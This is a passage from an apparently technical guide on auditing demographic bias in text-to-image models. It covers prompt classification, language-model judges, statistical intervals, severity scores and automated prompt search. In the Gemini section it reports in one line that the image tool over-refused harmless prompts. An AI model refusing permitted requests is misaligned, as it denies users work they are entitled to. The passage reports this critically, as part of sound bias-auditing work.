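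It is better to sort prompts into three classes than two: those that fix a value, those that hint at one, and those that are neutral. Prompts with hints that nobody notices will still be classed as neutral, so an auditor should try several wordings before attributing a skew to the model alone.

### Classifying some examples

The table applies the three classes to gender, with the values "female" and "male".

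| Prompt | What the wording does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a female nurse | names the value | fixes "female" |
| a photo of an actress | uses a noun that includes the value | fixes "female" |
| a photo of a nurse who is not a man | excludes the other value | fixes "female" |
| a photo of a nurse with a beard | mentions something much more common with one value | hints at "male" |
| a photo of a pope | refers to a group whose members all share the value | fixes "male" |
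| a photo of a nurse | names an occupation with a stereotype | neutral |

The label for the third example depends on the list of values. If the list also includes "androgynous", excluding men leaves two possibilities, so the prompt no longer determines a single value. An auditor who changes the list therefore has to check the labels again.

A beard is only a hint because a picture of a bearded woman would be unusual but not wrong. Hints can be much weaker, like the scarf and the briefcase in Li and colleagues' prompts.

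The pope is harder, because the word itself says nothing about gender. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, labelled 60 such descriptions by hand for a benchmark called DivBench. Of these, 20 leave gender and race open, 20 fix the gender and 20 fix the race. The researchers accepted three reasons for treating a value as fixed:

- The language implies it, as with "actress".
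- An institution's rules or history require it. Only a baptised man can become pope.
- The group is well documented and nobody in it has the other value. No woman has been president of the United States.

They checked the facts against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database that can, for example, list the gender of every king of France.

The last of the three reasons is the weakest. It fixes the gender for "a portrait of a past US president", but someone who asks for "a US president giving a speech" may want a fictional one, in which case a woman would be a reasonable answer. It seems safer to treat the record as fixing the value only when the prompt refers to real people or events, and as a hint otherwise. Some other labels also rest on fine distinctions. For example, DivBench treats "maid" as fixing the gender but "housekeeper" as leaving it open, although the work is similar.

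Prompts for nurses are classified differently from prompts for popes because nurses include both men and women. Most real nurses are women, but that doesn't affect the classification. An auditor who thinks this imbalance matters can account for it in the reference distribution. Using it to classify the prompt would remove nurses from the audit.

### Asking a language model

People can label a few hundred test prompts, but not every prompt that reaches a running service. Cheng and colleagues note that a language model can check whether a prompt is biased. Their prototype used Google's Gemma 2 for this, Stable Diffusion to generate the images, and a small vision-language model, moondream, to label them. When the language model classifies a prompt as biased, the service returns the image without adding it to the fairness count. The proof that the service stays within its fairness limits assumes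 that these classifications are always correct.

Friedrich and colleagues ask Llama 3 indirectly, by having it fill in blanks for gender and descent in a sentence that describes the face of, say, a pope. They repeat this several times and take a majority vote. The approach is simple, but it may lead the model to give the typical answer, such as "female" for a nurse, instead of all the possible ones.

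A direct question can include the definition. For gender, it might read:

> You will read a prompt for an image generator. The concept group is gender, with the values "female" and "male". Decide what the wording of the prompt requires.
>
> Answer FIXES if a picture with a different value would be wrong, because of either the prompt's words or established facts about the real people or events it refers to.
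>
> Answer HINTS if something in the prompt makes one value more likely, but a picture with a different value would still be correct.
>
> Answer NEUTRAL in all other cases, including prompts that do not involve people.
>
> Do not treat the usual gender of people in an occupation as a hint. Do not consider what an image generator would probably draw. If you answer FIXES or HINTS, name the value and quote the words that led to your answer.

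The list of values lets the judge handle "not a man", and the reference to facts lets it handle prompts about popes. The judge may not guess what a generator would draw, because that would make the definition circular again. The quoted words make the answers easier to check. If the judge says that "a photo of a nurse" fixes "female" and quotes "nurse", the mistake is obvious.

### How much the definition matters

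*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), a study of news articles, suggests that language models are very sensitive to this kind of definition. In the study, 354 people and four language models rated 300 articles for four categories of bias, such as linguistic bias and gender bias. Each category had three definitions with different meanings, each in a short and a long version. Linguistic bias, for instance, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who is responsible, or demeaning labels. Each person saw only one definition per category, while each model rated every article under all of them.

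Changing the definition of linguistic bias moved the average human rating by up to 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 6. For the models, the largest shift was between 1.08 and 1.47 points. For gender bias, the largest shift was 0.34 points for people and 0.96 for GPT-4o. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which detected almost no gender bias under any of the definitions. Making a definition longer without changing its meaning had little effect on people's or models' ratings.

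This supports defining "biased" exactly, and it suggests that extra explanation won't help if the definition is wrong. A judge given an output-based definition will probably label "a photo of a nurse" as biased, which is correct under that definition. The evidence is indirect because rating a whole article is more subjective than classifying a short prompt. Newer models than these four might also behave differently, though the effect appeared in models from four different developers.

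In three of the four categories, the definition mattered most for articles with middling ratings, so it will probably matter most for prompts that only hint at a value. The models also gave almost the same confidence score every time, even when a new definition had changed their ratings considerably. An auditor therefore can't use a judge's confidence scores to identify doubtful ratings.

Wessel and colleagues recommend trying at least two definitions with different meanings and reporting how much the results vary. For prompts, one definition could be based on what the wording requires and another on what a typical reader would picture. A person should recheck any prompt whose class changes between the two.

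### Testing the judge on hand-labelled prompts

Before using a prompt judge, an auditor should compare its answers with labels from people:

1. Collect at least 40 prompts for each class. Include all the kinds in the table of examples, and take some from the audit itself.
2. Add pairs that differ only in the relevant word, such as "ballet dancer" and "ballerino", which DivBench labels as open and as fixing the gender.
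3. Have two people label every prompt separately, using the same definition as the judge. Set aside any prompts on which they can't agree, and report how many there were.
4. Give the judge one prompt at a time and repeat the whole run, in case its answers vary.
5. Count the answers separately for each class.

Suppose that a judge gives these answers for 120 prompts (the counts are invented):

| Label from people | Judge: fixes | Judge: hints | Judge: neutral |
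|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes (40) | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Hints (40) | 5 | 27 | 8 |
| Neutral (40) | 4 | 3 | 33 |

The judge is right for 97 of the 120 prompts, or 81%. For an audit, the most important number is the 4 in the bottom row, because these are neutral prompts that the judge would wrongly remove. They make up 10% of the 40 neutral prompts. If they include the nurse and firefighter prompts, the judge is probably relying on stereotypes. Even a judge that made no such mistakes on 40 neutral prompts could have a true error rate of up to about 7% on neutral prompts, at 95% confidence.

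Dai and colleagues ran a similar test in which four language models labelled each prompt as neutral, stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. When given all three versions of a scene together, the models identified the neutral one in 78% to 99% of cases. When given each prompt alone, as a prompt judge would be, they labelled 74% to 89% of the neutral prompts correctly.

These figures may overstate the errors. Each prompt was labeled according to the kind of prompt another language model had been asked to write, and no person had confirmed the labels. Many of the scenes labeled neutral contain cues, so some answers counted as errors may be good ones.

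Other errors had a different cause. Qwen3-30B labelled "A plumber fixing a sink under a kitchen counter" as neutral because it treated the plumber as an ordinary part of the scene, but being a plumber was the attribute under test. A prompt can be neutral about gender and still specify an occupation, so the question has to name the concept group.

Language models used as judges need to be checked against labels from people, not just against each other, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. In the news study, the ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with each other, while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51.

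### Finding the attributes a prompt leaves open

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, use a language model for a related task. They want to know which details the image model will have to fill in, so that they can vary those details deliberately. Their method works as follows:

1. The language model receives the prompt, along with an explanation that image generators add details the prompt doesn't mention.
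2. It names every category that could be affected, such as gender, age or colour, and lists all the relevant values. The instructions tell it to omit any category with only one value, and they include a sample answer that covers gender, race and age.
3. The program picks values at random and adds them to the prompt, for example "gender: non-binary".

If the answer lists several values for gender, the prompt presumably leaves gender open. If the answer omits gender, either the prompt already specifies it or gender is irrelevant. This ambiguity makes the output less useful for an audit than a direct answer.

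Sakurai and Sato tried the method on 131 occupations, with prompts of the form "A portrait photo of [profession]". These prompts are gender-neutral unless the job title is gendered. GPT-4o listed at least two genders for every occupation. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" for 21 and only "female" for 14, even though it was supposed to leave out categories with a single value. It therefore treated 35 occupations, or 27%, as if the job determined the worker's gender.

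The results for nurses differed depending on which language model chose the values. For each method, Sakurai and Sato generated 210 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and classified them by their similarity to reference portraits. Without any intervention, at least 199 of the nurses were closest to portraits of women, compared with at least 198 when DeepSeek-V3 chose the values. When GPT-4o chose them, at least 95 were closest to portraits of men.

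Sakurai and Sato describe the DeepSeek result as a possible overcorrection in one place, but elsewhere suggest that the language model's own bias made it overlook some values. The second explanation fits better, because the number of women hardly changed. Both language models are now old, and a current one might not make this mistake, but the test is easy to repeat with any candidate model.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake, listing eight categories, including gender, race, age and profession, for the single word "inspiration". The resulting images no longer reflected the original prompt. Sakurai and Sato blame the sample answer in the instructions, which was all about people. A sample with an empty answer, for a prompt such as "a bowl of fruit", might help prevent this.

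### What each kind of mistake costs

A judge that wrongly calls neutral prompts biased can hide bias in the image model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor tests 20 occupations and the image model draws at least 90% of the people as one gender for 8 of them. The correct result is that 40% of the occupations are heavily skewed. If the judge removes 6 of those 8 because it shares the stereotypes, only 2 of the remaining 14 are skewed, or 14%. Removing 6 occupations at random would have made much less difference on average, but the judge's removals are not random because it and the image model are likely to have learned the same stereotypes.

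If a judge labels a constrained prompt such as "a pope" neutral, an audit will count images of only male popes as evidence of bias. This makes the model look more biased than it is, but readers can spot the mistake if they see the list of prompts. The mistake is more serious in a service that tries to diversify its images, because the service may change something the user asked for.

Google's Gemini is the best-known example of unwanted diversification. On 22 February 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google had paused Gemini's image generator after criticism of its historical images. According to Friedrich and colleagues, these included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes.

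*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day by Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), explained what had happened. Google wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, but its tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan's examples were "a Black teacher in a classroom" and people in particular historical contexts. The first names a value and the second can fix one through facts, so both belong in the class "fixes". Raghavan also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so it is unclear whether Google used a prompt judge.

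Models other than Gemini have this problem too. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested prompts for historical scenes that included an instruction to show diverse people. In the tests on race, 54.7% of cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those became less accurate, so about 35% of all cases became both more diverse and less accurate.

Friedrich and colleagues measure both kinds of mistake using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the values shown in the images that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct values that the images show. If a model draws both men and women as popes, one of the two values is correct, so its precision for gender is 1/2 and its recall is 1. If it draws only men as farmers, when both values are correct, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. These examples count each value once, however many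 images show it, so one female pope in 100 images lowers the precision as much as 50 would.

Most of the models they tested had high precision but low recall, meaning they rarely changed a fixed value but showed too little variety elsewhere. Adobe Firefly had the best recall but lower precision. The researchers then tried to diversify the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding genders and races at random lowered precision, because it also affected prompts like "pope". Both scores improved when Llama 3 first decided which attributes to vary and rewrote the prompts accordingly. This is good evidence that a prompt judge can help, although the benchmark has only 60 entries and a vision-language model labelled the images.

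Even a correct classification doesn't guarantee a good result. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary occupation prompts with versions designed to increase diversity. Given the ordinary prompts, four of the five image models drew mostly women as nurses. The altered prompts often produced more variety but sometimes overshot. Grok-2, for example, drew few or no White people in several occupations.

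An audit and a running service should treat doubtful prompts differently because their mistakes have different consequences. When it is unclear whether a prompt fixes a value, a service should usually leave the prompt unchanged, since the user may have intended that value. An audit should keep the doubtful prompts and report them separately from the clearly neutral ones. It should also publish the prompts it excluded, along with the judge's reasons, so that readers can check whether neutral prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" were wrongly excluded.

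## Telling guaranteed bias from typical bias

A model given a neutral prompt may draw every nurse as a woman, or only most of them. If it draws women 94% of the time, a user who wants a male nurse can try again, and 20 pictures will include at least one man about 71% of the time. If it draws only women, trying again won't help, and the user has to change the prompt. The two cases can look the same in a small sample.

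### Definitions and thresholds

Let $P(v \mid p)$ be the probability that an image shows the value $v$ when the prompt is $p$, leaving out unrelated images. The two kinds of bias are then

$$\text{guaranteed: } P(v \mid p) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{typical: } t \le P(v \mid p) < 1$$

where $t$ is a threshold below 1. The first is what Cheng and colleagues mean by a prompt that "always" leads to one value. For the second, they offer only the footnote about a "probabilistic guarantee", which gives no number. The auditor therefore has to choose $t$.

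A threshold of 0.5 is useless for a group with two values, because one of them always accounts for at least half the images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, use 0.7. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, and had five models generate 200 images for each. They call a prompt "female-dominated" if at least 70% of its usable images show women and "female-leaning" if the share is between 50% and 70%, with matching terms for men.

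An auditor can justify a threshold by considering what users see. Suppose a service shows four pictures at a time. If 70% of a prompt's images show women, all four pictures will show women 24% of the time. This rises to 41% at a share of 80%, 66% at 90% and 81% at 95%. An auditor who worries that users will rarely see an alternative might therefore choose 0.8 or 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 is better for finding prompts that are almost guaranteed to show one value, but a model that draws nine women for every man would fall below it.

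A fixed threshold works best for groups with few values. If a group has ten values and one appears in half the images, that value has five times its equal share but still falls below a threshold of 0.7. The auditor should set the threshold before seeing the images.

### What a sample can show about a guarantee

A bias is not guaranteed if even one image is a true exception. In the invented set of nurse images, three show men, so the prompt doesn't guarantee a woman. If there is only one exception, someone should look at the image, because the judge may have mislabelled it.

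No practical sample can prove a guarantee. A computer has a finite number of seeds, so in principle someone could try them all, but there are usually billions. What a sample can do is limit how common exceptions are. If a share $e$ of a prompt's images are exceptions, the chance that $n$ independent images contain none is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives a 95% upper bound:

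$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Images, all showing the same value | Exceptions could still make up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

For larger samples, $3/n$ is a good approximation. Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 nurses from each of six models, so men could make up at most about 0.6% of the nurses each model draws for that mix of prompts. D'Incà and colleagues generated only ten images per caption, so although they report that Stable Diffusion XL drew only men for the traffic officer, up to a quarter of the officers it draws could still be women.

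Small samples often make typical bias look guaranteed. If 94% of the nurses a model generates are women, ten images have a 54% chance of showing no men. The chance is 29% with 20 images and 4.5% with 50. "No exceptions in 50 images, so at most 5.8% with 95% confidence" is therefore a better description than "always".

### A confidence interval for the nurses

For typical bias, the auditor needs a range of plausible values for the share. Start with 45 women in 50 images, which treats the two unreadable nurses as not showing a woman. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two ends. The lower end $p_L$ is the share at which 45 or more women would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

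$$\sum_{k=45}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, p_L^{\,k}\, (1-p_L)^{50-k} = 0.025$$

This gives $p_L$ = 78.2%. The upper end is 96.7%, the share at which 45 or fewer women would appear only 2.5% of the time.

The bias is typical at threshold $t$ if the whole interval lies at or above $t$, and not typical if the whole interval lies below $t$. If the interval extends from below $t$ to $t$ or above, the sample is too small to decide.

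| Count | 95% interval | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of all 50 images | 78.2% to 96.7% | typical | undecided |
| 45 of 48 readable images | 82.8% to 98.7% | typical | typical |

The definition leaves out unrelated images, so the second row applies. But the result at 0.8 depends on two pictures of people's backs, which an auditor should report.

The result also depends on the choice of test, so the auditor should choose the test in advance as well. A one-sided test checks only whether the share is above 80%. If the share were exactly 80%, a set of 50 images would include 45 or more women 4.8% of the time, so the first row would narrowly pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

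The number of images needed depends mostly on how close the true share is to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the auditor wants an 80% chance of a clear result. This takes around 110 images if the true share is 90% and around 470 if it is 85%. A threshold close to 1 also requires many images. Even if all 50 images in a sample show women, the auditor can't conclude that the true share is at least 95%, because up to 5.8% of the model's images could still be exceptions.

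These calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the same model, prompt and settings. They don't apply to a chat service that is designed to make each picture different from the last.

### Published examples from weak to nearly complete skew

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Concept2Concept, a method for finding what a model adds to a prompt. An object detector, which names and locates things in a picture, lists the concepts in each generated image. The software then calculates how often each concept appears and which concepts appear together.

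One experiment used nine prompts of the form "A photo of a [young] person [jogging]", combining three ages with jogging, sprinting and running. The model was a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Women appeared in roughly 60% of the jogging images, and men in about 80% of the running images. The appendix lists 300 images, apparently for each prompt, since it also gives a total of roughly 3,000. There would then be about 900 images of joggers, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The joggers therefore lean toward women, but at a threshold of 0.7 only the runners' bias toward men counts as typical.

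The strongest skew was in 100 images of "a person with a disability" from Stable Diffusion 2.1, nearly all of which showed a wheelchair. This is typical bias at almost any threshold. A rounded figure can't show whether the bias is also guaranteed, because a single exception would rule that out.

These frequencies aren't quite shares of concept group values, because an image can contain both a man and a woman, and an image with neither still counts toward the total. To use Concept2Concept for gender, an auditor would first have to assign each image a single value or "unrelated".

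Abdel Magid and colleagues also measure how much a concept's frequency depends on the prompt, by dividing the standard deviation of that frequency across prompts by its average. For example, if women appear in 60% of the images for one prompt and 20% for another, the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the result is 0.5. A concept that appears equally often for every prompt scores 0.

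Girrbach and colleagues found an even wider range when they grouped similar prompts. Women made up about 96% of the people in images of nursing jobs, 68% for laundry, 46% for job applications and almost 0% for installers. One group of prompts, about parents and sons, produced about 2% women, but those prompts contained the word "son", so they weren't gender-neutral.

Averages over prompts or models can hide typical bias. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with GPT Image 1.5 on four neutral prompts. Gemini drew mostly women for every wording, while GPT drew mostly men except when the prompt used "someone", which produced mostly women. An auditor should therefore calculate each group's share for each model and prompt before combining them.

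### Comparing the same counts with different references

Typical bias depends on how large a share is, not on whether that share departs from a reference distribution, so one can occur without the other. The joggers aren't typically women at a threshold of 0.7, but the share of women is clearly above half. The invented nurses are typically women at 0.8, but the share of women may match the real workforce.

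The table compares the 45 women among 48 readable nurses with four references. The workforce figure is real and the training-data figures are invented.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Difference from 94% | Inside the interval of 83% to 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +44 points | no |
| US registered nurses | 87% | +7 points | yes |
| Training images of nurses | 80% | +14 points | no |
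| Training images whose captions don't mention gender | 92% | +2 points | yes |

A "yes" means only that the sample doesn't rule out the reference. With 500 images and the same share of women, the interval would be narrow enough to exclude 87%.

D'Incà and colleagues use equal shares, which require no outside data. Sambandham and Schön (2026) also use equal shares in *Embedding Arithmetic*, because they consider it subjective and difficult to set a separate target for each profession. This reason is practical, but using equal shares also means choosing a target.

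Workforce figures are better for checking whether pictures misrepresent who does a job, but the right figure can be hard to find. Gupta and Brown's prompt "cleaner" could refer to building cleaners, who are about 29% women in the US, or to housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. They used a combined figure of 46%. The models drew only 8% to 20% women, so women are underrepresented relative to all three figures, but by different amounts.

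The measured bias also depends on which country's statistics the images are compared with. *BAFIS* (2026) compared images from German prompts with German employment statistics and found no increase in bias, unlike earlier comparisons with US figures. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models produced a smaller share of men than the German statistics show. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their use of US figures favours one national perspective.

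Training-data shares can show whether a model exaggerates what it learned. In Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in generated and training images. For the engineers mentioned in Smith and colleagues' survey, $G$ was 10 and $T$ was 25, so $A$ = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

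However, many training captions mention gender, whereas the test prompts don't. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the female mechanics had captions with a gender word, compared with 30% of the male ones. Among training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images, so the amplification disappears in this comparison.

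Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 images for each occupation and prompt. The average amplification was 12.57 points when they used all captions that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 points when they excluded captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. The model is old, but the same problem could affect any comparison between prompts and captions. Few auditors can make this comparison, because many developers don't publish their training data.

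The reference an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can say that a model "draws mostly women" without any reference, but needs workforce data to say that it "draws more women than there are in the profession." If the auditor publishes the raw counts, readers can compare them with other references.

### Severity scores

A severity score expresses a whole set of shares as one number, which makes it possible to rank many concept groups. D'Incà and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the values:

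$$\bar{H} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c}{\log |C|}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of value $c$ and $|C|$ is the number of values. A value that never appears contributes 0. For a 90/10 split, the sum is $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.325$. Dividing by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ gives −0.469, so the score is 0.53.

| Split between two values | Severity |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1.00 |
| 90/10 | 0.53 |
| 60/40 | 0.03 |
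| 50/50 | 0.00 |

The invented nurse example, with its 45 to 3 split, scores 0.66. The scale is far from linear. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 adds only 0.03, but going from 90/10 to 100/0 adds 0.47. Moderate skews therefore get low scores, and someone who sees a score of 0.53 might not guess that nine out of ten images show the same value.

The score doesn't show which value is more common, and it depends on which values the auditor lists. Adding a third value that never appears raises the score of a 90/10 split from 0.53 to 0.70. Small samples also inflate the score. With ten images per caption, a perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.08 on average, because ten images usually don't split exactly in half.

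The 55 participants in D'Incà and colleagues' study also rated how strong each bias was from 0 to 10. Their average ratings differed from the severity scores by 0.15 on average, evidently on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly close, although people's impressions of ten images are subject to the same sampling error as the score.

Sambandham and Schön report the entropy itself, so their scale is reversed and 0 means only one value appears. They generated 100 images for each occupation. Nurses scored 0.00 for gender on both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and mechanics scored 0.08 on FLUX.1-dev. A 99-to-1 split gives a score of 0.08, so the prompt for a mechanic doesn't guarantee a gender, provided that the one exception was labelled correctly. The prompt for a nurse might guarantee one, although a sample of 100 could miss exceptions that make up 3% of the images it produces.

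This small difference may matter for reducing bias. DebiasVL, a method that changes the numerical representation of the prompt, raised the entropy for FLUX.1-dev's mechanics from 0.08 to 0.86 (a split of about 72 to 28) but left the nurses at 0.00. This is one comparison between two jobs, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the method had a small effect on both.

Averaging scores over several groups loses more information. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven recent models on emergency scenes without specifying anyone's gender, age or skin tone. Overall scores ranged from 17.55 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.12 for Qwen-Image-2512. The overall score appears to be the average of the scores for the three groups. For example, Qwen-Image-2 got 28.95 for gender and 21.05 each for age and skin tone, which average 23.68. Two models could therefore have the same overall score even if one is skewed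 mainly in gender and the other mainly in age.

### Measuring skew without a concept group

The measures described so far require an auditor to name the values. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) proposes three measures that don't. A captioning model describes each image, and software extracts the objects from the caption.

**Distribution bias** measures how evenly a model uses the objects it adds, and despite its name, a higher value means less bias. The software counts each object, sorts the counts, rescales them so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. If three added objects appear 10, 6 and 2 times, the rescaled counts are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the area is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. If the counts are 10, 3 and 2, the area is 0.63.

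**Jaccard hallucination** compares the objects in the prompt with those in the image. It is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct objects that appear in both. If the prompt asks for an apple and the image shows an apple and a tree, the value is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The value also rises if the image leaves out an object from the prompt.

**Generative miss rate** is the share of images in which a classifier doesn't recognise what the prompt asked for.

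To test these measures, Vice and colleagues altered models to favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. The area under the curve shrank as the built-in preference grew. This is a sensible check because they knew which models were more biased.

In Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the three measures form a single score:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\log} = -\big(\ln B_D + \ln(1 - H_J) + \ln(1 - M_G)\big)$$

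$B_D$ is distribution bias, $H_J$ is Jaccard hallucination and $M_G$ is the miss rate. A higher combined score means more bias. The study covered 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, with three images for each of 100 objects. General-purpose and photorealistic models both averaged about −1.60, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for animation models. General-purpose models tended to become less biased over time, while art and animation models became more biased.

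The combined score improved from −1.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for 3.5 Large, but distribution bias hardly changed (11.73, 11.80 and 11.58). Most of the improvement came from Jaccard hallucination, which fell from 0.56 to 0.49, so the newer model improved mainly by following the prompt more closely. Hallucination averaged about 0.55 across all 103 models. By the formula, this means that 45% of the objects overlapped, although the paper's text gives 55%.

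These measures can flag a model that keeps adding the same objects, even objects nobody thought to list. But they treat any departure from the prompt as bias. An animation model that missed the requested object in 79% of its images got the highest score, 3.37. A model that draws every nurse as a woman could still score well. The list of words behind the score can be more useful than the score itself for detecting gender bias. In the 2023 study, which used gender-neutral prompts, the captions of Kandinsky's images contained "man" 2,033 times and "woman" 536 times. Three images per object are far too few to detect typical bias for any one prompt.

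### False alarms when testing many prompts

A test at the 5% level will wrongly find a skew in up to one in 20 balanced prompts. An auditor who tests 20 independent balanced prompts has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing 40 prompts for each of five concept groups takes 200 tests, which would produce around ten false alarms on average if all the prompts were balanced.

The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real skews. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings, which is usually enough for an audit. It works like this:

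1. Calculate a p-value for each test, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the prompt is balanced.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the one in position $k$ with $0.05 \times k/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests.
4. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report that test and all those before it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten other prompts against an equal split, using 50 readable images per prompt. The table shows the five prompts with the smallest p-values (the counts are invented).

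| Position | Images of the more common gender | p-value | Limit | Report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 of 50 | below 0.0001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 36 of 50 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 35 of 50 | 0.0066 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 34 of 50 | 0.0153 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 33 of 50 | 0.0328 | 0.025 | no |

The other five have larger p-values that also exceed their limits. Without a correction, the auditor would report five prompts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves four, and the Bonferroni correction leaves two.

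Gupta and Brown applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to ten tests, mostly comparisons between models, and all nine significant results remained significant. They didn't apply it to the 80 combinations of occupation and model, which they judged by a margin of 9.8 points. This probably made little difference, because only about four combinations would fall outside the margin by chance if all 80 were balanced, and 64 fell outside it.

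A high threshold combined with enough images also prevents most false alarms. Girrbach and colleagues dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images for a model. With 100 images, a balanced prompt would reach 70% for either gender about once in 13,000 times, so even 16,000 combinations of prompt and model would produce only one or two false alarms. Errors are still likely near the threshold, because a prompt whose true share is 65% would reach 70% about one time in six.

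Claims about guarantees also need a correction for the number of prompts tested. If 20 prompts each show no exceptions in 50 images, the 5.8% bound holds for each prompt separately with 95% confidence. For all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor has to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which raises each bound to 11.3%.

Even after a correction, the most extreme share in a long list is probably an overestimate, because prompts that look more skewed by chance are more likely to top the list. The auditor should generate new images for the top prompts and report the new shares.

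## Choosing test prompts and generating the images

The counts from an audit apply only to the prompts it used. A model that draws both men and women for "a photo of a nurse" might still draw only women for "a nurse comforting a child". Auditors can fill in a template, take prompts from a published benchmark, or have software search for neutral-looking prompts that produce skewed images.

### Templates and benchmarks

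A template is a fixed sentence with a gap, such as "a photo of a [profession]". It is easy to check that such a prompt is neutral, and when two professions give different results, no other difference in the wording can explain it. Five of the seven earlier benchmarks that Dai and colleagues list use templates.

Template prompts cover very little of what people type, and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* shows how this can mislead. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts of the form "A photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", and 53% of the images showed men. This average looks balanced only because occupations drawn mostly as men and those drawn mostly as women cancelled each other out.

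They also tested a version of the model that another team had fine-tuned to reduce bias. Men appeared in 49% of its images with the template prompts, 59% with prompts written by a language model, and 76% with prompts found by a search. The fine-tuning had apparently worked best for prompts like those in its training set.

### Bias-Guided Prompt Search

The search in that paper, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, has a language model write a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a classifier steers it toward a chosen value such as "male":

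1. The researchers instruct Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, to write a prompt for a photo of a person without mentioning gender.
2. At each step, the program holds ten unfinished prompts and samples 100 possible continuations of them.
3. It runs one denoising step of the image model on ten half-finished images, using each continuation as the prompt. A simple classifier reads the numbers in the model's middle layer and estimates the probability that the finished image will show a man.
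4. It scores all 100 continuations and keeps the best ten.
5. It stops when the prompts are complete or reach 20 tokens, and returns the one with the highest score.

The score of a prompt $s$ is

$$J(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{male} \mid x_i, s)\right)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the language model would write $s$, $x_i$ is the noise behind the $i$-th image, and $K$ is 10. The first term favours natural sentences that follow the instructions, and the second favours skewed images. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

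Suppose that prompt A has $\log P(s) = -30$ and an average classifier estimate of 0.6, while the less natural prompt B has −40 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 10$, A scores higher (−35.1 versus −41.1 for B), but with $\lambda = 100$, B scores higher (−50.5 versus −81.1 for A).

For each method and target gender, the researchers produced 100 prompts, removed those that revealed the gender, and generated ten new images for each of the rest. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

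| Source of the prompts | Men, when seeking men | Women, when seeking women | Prompts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation template | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Language model, told to be neutral | 69% | 27% | 1% |
| Language model, told to bias the images subtly | 85% | 46% | 2% |
| Search, $\lambda = 100$ | 91% | 66% | 16–17% |

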